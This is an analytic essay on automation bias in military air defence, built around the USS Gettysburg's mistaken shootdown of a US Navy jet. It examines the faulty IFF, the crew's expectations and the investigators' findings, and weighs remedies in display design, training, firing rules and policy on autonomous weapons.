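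The carrier's staff reassigned some strike aircraft to help with the defence. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The reassignment also meant the jets' movements no longer matched the original plan, which his crew had not understood well.

The times below are in UTC, three hours behind local time. Shukla's chronology lists some events out of order, so his times are approximate.

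| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, which returns just after 21:00 | Shukla; Air Force Times |
| 18:21 | An E-2D radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles | Shukla |
| 20:03 | The E-2D tracks eight more threats | Shukla |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft land, but defending fighters, refuelling jets and the E-2D are still flying | Shukla |
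| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks | Shukla |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | Gettysburg fires the first missile | Shukla; Air Force Times |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires the second missile | Shukla |

While the remaining jets were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's SPY-1 radar so that a helicopter could land, and the E-2D's radar was faulty. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

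Accounts differ on when the radar regained full coverage. According to TWZ, the ship kept coverage reduced until shortly before it fired. Shukla writes that the helicopter was still approaching when the first missile launched, and that nobody had warned its crew. Either way, the operators had little time to watch the jets with the full radar before deciding what they were.

The first jet was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots (about 155 metres per second) and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet, about five nautical miles behind, used its afterburners to evade the other missile, which missed by about 100 feet. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

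In its first statement, the military mentioned only the jet that crashed. The Maritime Executive later relayed a Fox News report about the second aircraft, and the investigation revealed the third. Naval Air Force Atlantic told TWZ that the downed jet had been on a refuelling mission, although some accounts describe the jets as returning from the strike.

### Almost five minutes without an order

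The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior forbids it. When Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging the first track, it could therefore continue without a reply from the carrier.

According to Air Force Times, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff then noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who supervised the battle for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

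The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented it. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators still concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in before the second shot. For the rest of the five minutes, the group relied on Gettysburg's crew not to fire on the third aircraft.

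TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with there being no order to cease fire if the calls came from people without the authority to stop the engagement.

### When a missing reply means nothing

A missing IFF reply is evidence against a friendly aircraft only if the equipment would have shown a reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew thinks a track has a 10% chance of being hostile before it checks IFF. Hostile aircraft never reply. Friendly ones fail to reply 5% of the time when the equipment works and always seem silent when it is down. If d is the chance that the equipment is down, then

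P(hostile, given no reply) = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × [d + (1 − d) × 0.05]).

| Chance that the IFF is down | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% |

An operator who fires when the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 20% would shoot at the silent track if the IFF were known to be working and hold fire if it were known to be down. Knowing only that it often failed would help less. If each of the five failures in the last five hours had lasted 12 minutes, the IFF would have been down 20% of the time. The operator should then have lowered the estimate from 69% to 32%, but would still have fired.

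Trusting a second broken system makes the error worse. Suppose the crew also expects a Link 16 position report from every friendly aircraft, and these reports go missing 5% of the time, independently of IFF failures. If a track has neither an IFF reply nor a Link 16 report, a crew that trusts both systems would put the chance that it is hostile at 98%. If both systems are down, the actual chance is still 10%.

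The three-hour Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before Gettysburg fired, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets did not appear as friendly. But the investigators also listed a problem with the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity, so the crew might not have seen those reports even with a working connection.

Even if the crew had known IFF was broken and ignored it, their belief that every friendly aircraft had landed would have affected the decision. If they had already thought the track 90% likely to be hostile, a missing IFF reply would not have changed that estimate. Telling the new watch about the fault might therefore not have saved the jets unless someone also told them that aircraft were still returning.

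The Tornado was wrongly labelled hostile, and a crew can check such a label against the aircraft's later movements. On Gettysburg, by contrast, "unknown" fairly described what the system could establish, and the crew added the hostile identity themselves. The mistake began like an omission error, because they failed to recognise friendly aircraft that the system had not reported, but it ended with them wrongly authorising fire.

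Detecting this mistake requires checking the equipment as well as the track. For example, an operator could look for a current IFF reply from the E-2D, which was still flying. If there was no reply, the missing replies from the jets would mean little. A reply from the E-2D would be less informative, because the fault was intermittent and might affect one aircraft and not another.

By inference, a learned classifier could make the same mistake. If its developers trained it on data from working IFF equipment, it would treat a missing reply as a sign of a hostile aircraft even when the equipment was down, unless its inputs also included the fault status.

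### A former Aegis captain's account

Months before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His account relied on unnamed sources, and the Navy's findings confirm only parts of it.

Eyer wrote that Aegis automatically sends a last Mode 5 challenge and blocks the shot if the target gives a friendly reply. If so, this final safeguard depended on the same faulty IFF as the crew's earlier identification. He also wrote that ships under attack had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Under such an order, a crew could justify firing on an unknown track even if they doubted it was a missile.

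In Eyer's account, at least one operator did receive a valid reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and, after detecting the jet again, identified it as a missile. The correct identification would then have stayed with the old track. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but a software fault delayed the message. Eyer thought that either operator might have prevented the shootdown by speaking up.

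Eyer blamed software that the Navy had delivered without telling the ship about its faults. A Navy surface warfare officer later told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to the cruiser. This supports Eyer's claim of a wider software problem but does not confirm his account of what each operator saw.

### The investigators' findings

The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given the "totality of information available" to the captain. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a clear one, and that some earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control.

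The investigators cited "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, but the captain did not necessarily know about all of them. If an operator knew that a jet was friendly and did not tell him, he could not use that information. The finding is therefore partly a judgement on how the crew worked together.

The investigators also found that personnel across the strike group had enough time to prevent the shootdown. Early coverage had suggested otherwise; Fortune (2024), for instance, noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. If Gettysburg detected the jets at 23:23 and fired at 23:25, the crew had between one and three minutes. If it fired at the time Shukla gives, they had less than two. His times are too coarse to rule out a much shorter interval, but the investigators' finding suggests that the crew had more than the nine seconds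 in the worked case.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly enough to correct someone else's mistake, including a superior's. It matters especially under command by negation, where an engagement continues unless someone objects.

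This summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although it lists the IFF malfunction among the events of that night. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, gives the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 functions as one reason for its conclusion, so the equipment did play a part.

Responsibility extended beyond the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency.

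### Automation bias, expectation or unreported faults

Breaking Defense reports that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" about whether Link 16 and IFF were working. Both findings fit automation bias if a missing IFF reply counts as a system output.

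Several sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed. Anyone on duty who knew this had reason to doubt a missing reply, even if they did not know that the equipment was faulty at that moment. But the sailors who described the failures may not have been the ones who advised the captain to fire. An operator who reasonably believed that the IFF worked would not have been biased in treating a missing reply as evidence.

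The crew saw a missile in an "unknown" track because they expected one. They had spent hours under attack and thought their own jets were back on the carrier. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared the case to that of American fighter pilots in northern Iraq who shot down two U.S. Army helicopters in 1994 after coming to expect enemy aircraft. It appeared three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, before investigators had established what the crew believed, but their later findings support the comparison.

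The crew's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed may have come partly from their trust in the system. If they believed this partly because no friendly symbols remained on the screen, the same fault first led them to expect no friendly aircraft and then, through the missing replies, seemed to confirm that any new track was hostile. The published findings do not establish how they formed the belief.

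The evidence most directly supports the failure to report faults as a cause, because the logbook recorded IFF failures that the strike group did not know about. Reporting them could have led the group to require voice confirmation before firing, but would not necessarily have corrected the belief that the jets had landed. Unreported faults and mistaken expectations therefore appear to be the main causes, with automation bias as a plausible contributor. This makes the case a weaker example of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown.

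### The Navy's response

Navy officials said in December 2025 that the service had invested over $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis. They said work on the IFF software across the fleet was still under way. The Navy had also started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation, and Breaking Defense reports that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for putting lessons from such accidents into future training. A senior official acknowledged that he could not be fully confident the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong.

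DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, reported that tracking exercises in March 2025 also revealed performance problems on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class. The problems affected Aegis and the network that ships use to share radar data. The office also judged a newer version of the Aegis software unsuitable for operations because of concerns about its reliability and availability. The exercises took place nine months before the Navy announced its spending, so they cannot show whether later corrections worked.

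Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour, and that it is unclear from the redacted report whether the Navy fired him for cause. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, and any punishments, from the published report. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four investigations into the Truman's deployment. A senior official said the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but felt no obligation to publish them. Other captains therefore cannot tell from the public record how severely the Navy punished those responsible for the wrongful shot.

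## What display, training and rules can change

The Navy's repairs to Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown should give crews better evidence. Armed forces can also change how the screen shows that evidence, how crews practise and what their orders allow. Some of these remedies save the operator time, some make a wrong label easier to doubt, and some change how sure a frightened operator must be before firing. A remedy for another problem can add to the time pressure, because any step the operator must take after the prompt appears uses up part of the nine seconds.

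### Showing the evidence behind a label

A screen that explains why the software chose a label may not stop operators from trusting wrong labels too much. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a research game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, although participants finished sooner and were often more accurate. Romeo and Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed the research and similarly concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce the bias.

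The case of the landing jet suggests that explaining the software's label to the operator could backfire. The software classified the jet as a hostile cruise missile because it was fast, descending, pointed at the airfield and not responding to IFF. An operator who sees these four reasons may become more confident in the label because they are all true, even though they would be equally true of a friendly jet returning with a failed transponder.

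It would be more useful to show the feature that distinguishes landing jets from missiles, which is the jet's gradual slowing. An operator could easily miss this during a five-second check. If the software had already tracked the jet for 20 seconds before the prompt, it could draw the full drop in speed of 20 metres per second as a line beside the label, and the operator would need little extra time to see it. In Skitka's imaginary cockpit, students who saw the computer's report and the gauges side by side generally followed the more reliable of the two, which gives some support for this approach.

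A confidence figure also affects how much the operator trusts the label, but it changes the decision only if it moves that trust across the operator's firing threshold. An operator with a 20% threshold will fire whether the screen shows 72% or 95%. The figure would matter for the landing jets, whose hostile labels were right only 11% of the time, if the system calculated it separately for such tracks. If the screen showed 72% for every hostile label, it would not warn the operator about the labels most likely to be wrong.

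Even when a confidence figure is correct, the operator has no time to ask what it is based on. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American AI policy group ARI, Jacqueline Viteznik imagines a naval officer whose screen shows 94% confidence that a boat is hostile. The officer can't find out whether the radio signal behind that figure came from the boat or whether the training data included that type of hull.

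Showing operators whether the inputs are working could do more. With the invented figures from the Gettysburg example and the IFF down a fifth of the time, 100 hostile and 216 friendly aircraft out of 1,000 tracks will seem silent. An operator with a 20% threshold who doesn't know whether the IFF is working fires on all 316.

With a reliable status light, the same operator fires on silent tracks only while the IFF is working. That spares 180 friendly aircraft and lets 20 threats through. If a missed threat counts four times as much as a wrongful shot, the total harm falls from 216 to 116. Reading the light takes a fraction of a second, so the main drawback is the 20 missed threats. The crew could miss fewer if it had another way to check silent tracks during an outage. If the light stayed green during an intermittent fault, the operator would wrongly believe the IFF was working.

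### Making the operator check

Romeo and Conti think the most promising intervention is to increase users' engagement, because putting more effort into checking has made people less complacent about an AI's wrong recommendations. But prompting the students in Skitka's simulator to verify each instruction made no significant difference. The two findings are compatible, since people can read a reminder to check and still not check.

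Designers could go further and build the check into the procedure. The table applies three such designs to the nine-second example. The first requires the operator to record a judgement before seeing the label, which is assumed to take two extra seconds. The second locks the fire button until the operator has finished the check. In the third, the software sends the coded challenge itself while still classifying the track, and shows the result with the prompt.

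| Design | Checks finished in time | Mislabelled friendly aircraft fired on | Correctly labelled threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 64% | 0.4% |
| Operator judges before seeing the label | 23% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Fire button locked until the check is finished | 40% | 4% | 60% |
| Software runs the check before the prompt | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Asking the operator for a judgement first should weaken anchoring, because the operator forms a view before the label can influence it. But the two extra seconds this takes prevent many checks from finishing, so the operator fires on more friendly aircraft. Without the change, even an operator who disregarded one friendly reply in ten fired on only 67.6% of friendly aircraft. According to the RAF's board, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so they could easily have spared two seconds. The design could therefore help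 in a slow engagement and do harm in a fast one.

The locked button almost eliminates wrongful authorisations, but it also lets most threats through. If a missed threat counts four times as heavily as a wrongful shot, the locked button is far worse than changing nothing. It would suit the depot beside the busy airport, whose commander considered a wrongful shot worse than a missed threat.

Running the check in advance addresses the lack of time, and it is the only design in the table that greatly reduces wrongful shots without letting many threats through. It depends on the software starting the check early enough. If the software had to label the track first and then delayed the prompt for a five-second check, the operator would have four seconds left for steps that take five.

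An automatic check is also useful only if its equipment works. The last-moment Mode 5 challenge is one such check, but if Eyer's account is right, it relied on Gettysburg's faulty IFF. A separate channel, with a display that distinguished "no reply" from "no connection", would have been more useful.

### Practice with failures

Training takes no time from an engagement, and it can address complacency by letting crews experience wrong labels before they face one in a real engagement. Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate aids gives some reason to expect this to help, as does Skitka's success in explaining automation bias to students in advance. Neither result comes from air defence crews, and varying an aid's accuracy during use is different from showing people its failures in training.

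The proportion of wrong labels in drills would affect how much a crew trusts them. If instructors made nine out of ten hostile labels wrong, a crew might learn that such a label has a 10% chance of being right. An operator with a 20% threshold for firing would then hold fire whenever a check was unfinished and, in the worked example, fail to engage 60% of correctly labelled threats. Drills with about a quarter of hostile labels wrong would be closer to what the crew in that example should expect, but a real battery would need its own figures.

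The type of failure used in training also matters, because a crew that practised only with random errors might never learn that descending jets with silent transponders are the dangerous case. The Defense Science Board's "unbriefed surprises" could include such jets, a failed data link, or a friendly aircraft that returns after everyone believes the last one has landed.

Practice could also make the check faster. If it cut the check from five seconds to three without changing the spread of times, operators would finish the check in 60% of engagements instead of 40%, and wrongful authorisations would fall from 64% to 46% of mislabelled friendly aircraft. Removing the one-in-ten bias would reduce them by less.

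### A second person and the fear of blame

A second person who can stop a shot adds attention only if that person looks for different evidence. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who were both busy and shared a screen did no better than students working alone.

Suppose instead that the second person only checks the track, over a separate channel that works equally well, and finishes within nine seconds in 40% of engagements, independently of the operator. At least one of the two people would finish in time in 64% of engagements, and they would fire on 42% of the mislabelled friendly aircraft. If both had to wait for the same busy radio operator, the gain could disappear.

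The second person can also keep checking after launch. In the worked case, the interceptor flies for ten seconds. If the operator fires at the end of the window and the crew can abort the missile until two seconds before impact, the second person has 17 seconds in all. At the pace of the earlier time budget, the check would finish 96% of the time, and the missile would hit only 14% of the mislabelled friendly aircraft. The crew would waste some interceptors, and about 1% of the real threats would get through because they had answered convincingly. If the operator fired after four seconds, the second person would have only 12 seconds, and the missile would hit 38% of the mislabelled friendly aircraft.

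Stopping an engagement after launch requires a missile that the crew can abort and a person with clear authority to abort it. That person must also use the authority in time, which the battle watch captain did not do during the Gettysburg shootdown.

Armed forces can also change what operators expect to be blamed for. If commanders judged operators by what they knew and checked, instead of by what the aircraft turned out to be, that could remove the career fears that lowered the threshold for firing from 20% to 10% in the earlier example. With the threshold back at 20%, an operator would still fire on an ordinary hostile label, at 72%, but would no longer fire on the landing jets, at 11%.

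Such reviews might also encourage operators to start a check. But an operator who checks mainly to have something to show the reviewers might miss the last moment to fire too often, exceeding the earlier limit of about 3.4%.

### Tighter firing rules when attacks are unlikely

A commander can address fear directly by replacing the operator's personal threshold for firing with an order, such as to hold fire until a check is finished. The value of this order depends on how many tracks are hostile. The next table applies it to 10,000 tracks, using the earlier error rates and the nine-second window.

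| Share of tracks that are hostile | Friendly aircraft spared by the order | Extra threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 6 |
| 5% | 114 | 294 |

On a quiet day, the order spares 20 friendly aircraft for every threat it lets through, but during an attack it lets through more threats than it spares friendly aircraft. For an operator who considers a missed threat four times as bad as a wrongful shot, a hostile label alone doesn't justify firing when fewer than about one track in 200 is hostile.

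It is hard to know when the share of hostile tracks has changed. The crew of the USS Stark were assuming a quiet day when the Exocets hit, and the first missile of a war may well arrive before anyone has loosened the rules. Commanders also need a fast way to cancel a tight order and must make sure the crew hears the cancellation.

### What international texts and American policy require

Governments have begun to name automation bias in texts on military AI. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, treats it mainly as a matter of training. In a provision quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", can make judgements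 that suit the context and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The provisional text of May 2025, also quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, told states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That wording could cover displays and procedures as well as training. But "as much as possible" is not a standard an outsider could check, and a state could claim to have met it by giving crews a single lecture. It would be easier to verify a requirement to test crews on tracks that the testers know are mislabelled and record how many the crews approve for fire.

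The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a new measure.

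Even a binding treaty might not cover the operator in the worked example. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. An air defence battery fits that description in automatic mode, but not in semi-automatic mode, where a person approves each shot. A treaty based on that description would not cover semi-automatic mode unless it also defined what an approval must involve.

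American policy has a similar gap. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). ARI objects that the directive does not define judgement, so an operator could comply by merely scanning a recommendation before approving it. Kahn thinks the wording is deliberately broad so that it covers many kinds of system and keeps people responsible for all of them. That breadth makes sense for systems as different as a drone and a Patriot battery, but it leaves each service to decide whether nine seconds are enough for an operator to exercise judgement.

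In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, already anticipates less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes it as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans now initiate them. In air defence, that would mean moving from semi-automatic towards automatic mode. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

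A written principle also needs people to apply it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would notice that a learned classifier had become overconfident, and a confidence display would then show the crew inflated confidence levels.

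### The proposal for a five-second minimum

ARI proposes a more specific rule, a default delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would cover decisions about people and about platforms such as ships when time is not critical. Commanders could waive or lengthen the delay.

Viteznik bases the figure on research in other settings. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. For an upper limit, she cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder for soldiers to identify friend and foe.

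The evidence on drivers is useful but indirect, since a driver can see the road while an operator may have to wait for an answer from elsewhere. The upper limit is based on a different kind of delay, the age of the position data. If a report is ten seconds old, a jet flying at 250 metres per second is 2.5 kilometres from its reported position. This error doesn't arise when an operator thinks for ten seconds while the radar keeps updating.

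Viteznik also cites the Tornado, but uses a doubtful figure of less than ten seconds instead of the RAF board's figure of one minute. She acknowledges that a five-second rule might not have saved the aircraft.

A minimum time before firing only stops operators from rushing. At the pace used in the earlier time budget, an operator who fired as soon as the rule allowed would have finished the check in only 11% of engagements, compared with 40% for one who used all nine seconds. The rule would help most where operators have plenty of time but don't use it.

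ARI exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions because the munitions arrive so quickly. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles, destroy rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down shells and rockets within seconds of detecting them. A five-second wait would make these systems useless, and their targets have nobody aboard. The same reasoning applies to the earlier case in which a hill hid the incoming track and left the operator four seconds, because a five-second rule without an exemption would have forbidden the shot.

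But in a system such as Patriot, the software's label would determine whether the exemption applied. The Tornado was labelled an anti-radiation missile, which is an incoming munition, so the rule would not have applied because of the same mistake the operator needed time to catch. This is much less of a problem for Trophy, which only engages projectiles about to hit the vehicle it protects. Exempting particular weapons, such as Trophy, would be safer than relying on the software's classification of the target.

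### Whether approval in seconds is control

Bode and Watts doubt that an operator's approval always amounts to control. They think control can become meaningless because the system is too fast and complex for its operator to deliberate, or because armed forces have handed so many tasks to machines that the operator has little left to decide. They worry that everyday military practice has made this reduced role seem acceptable without public debate.

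They set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including known weaknesses such as misclassified tracks. The operator must also understand the situation and be able to question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado were poorly placed to meet any of these conditions.

Only the last condition depends mainly on the window. A crew can learn a system's weaknesses months earlier and follow the friendly aircraft in its area all day. By this standard, the operator with nine seconds has some control, because a friendly reply that arrives in time reverses the decision. With four seconds, the operator would finish the check in about 7% of engagements, and it would be fair to call the approval nominal.

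Bode and Watts support their argument with a close study of four air defence systems involved in shootdowns. Those cases show that operator approval can fail, but not how often it works, because few people outside the unit hear about it when an operator refuses to fire on a mislabelled jet.

Kahn agrees that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but argues that armed forces have unusual power to shape how their people use machines, through testing, doctrine and training. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, which gives her argument some support. Bode and Watts accept that rigorous training is necessary but warn that it is "not a panacea". The time limit supports their caution, because even a perfectly calibrated operator with nine seconds to decide fires on 64% of the mislabelled friendly aircraft.

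In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) also accept that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene, but argue that good judgement often means seeing a situation correctly without working through rules. If so, a quick approval could still reflect good judgement. An experienced operator might need only two seconds to recognise a landing jet from the shape of its approach.

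An operator who has watched hundreds of landings on the display may well have that kind of intuition for friendly jets. But real cruise missiles are rare, and crews often don't learn which labels were wrong, so experience alone may teach them little about telling jets from missiles. Simulators could supply the missing examples if the simulated tracks resembled real ones.

For the fastest threats, people make the important decisions earlier, when they choose the system's mode, the zones in which it may fire and the criteria for a hostile label. Lack of time at the final decision may also be the wrong concern. In the case of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

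Deciding in advance where not to fire can prevent many wrongful authorisations. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If the battery never fires into its corridor, and half of the 19 mislabelled friendly aircraft fly through it, wrongful authorisations fall from about 12 to six without using any of the operator's time. If a missed threat counts four times as much as a wrongful shot, the corridor is worthwhile as long as no more than about 3% of the threats use it. An enemy who discovered the corridor could send many more threats through it, so planners would have to keep moving it and telling every pilot where it is.

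Bode and Watts would not consider such planning enough. They regard control at the moment of use as decisive, because choices made in advance cannot take account of a particular aircraft. That objection is strong when the operator has a minute and a working radio, but much weaker when the operator has four seconds. In four seconds the operator can hardly take account of the particular aircraft either, and an order to keep friendly jets out of the zone may be the jets' only protection.
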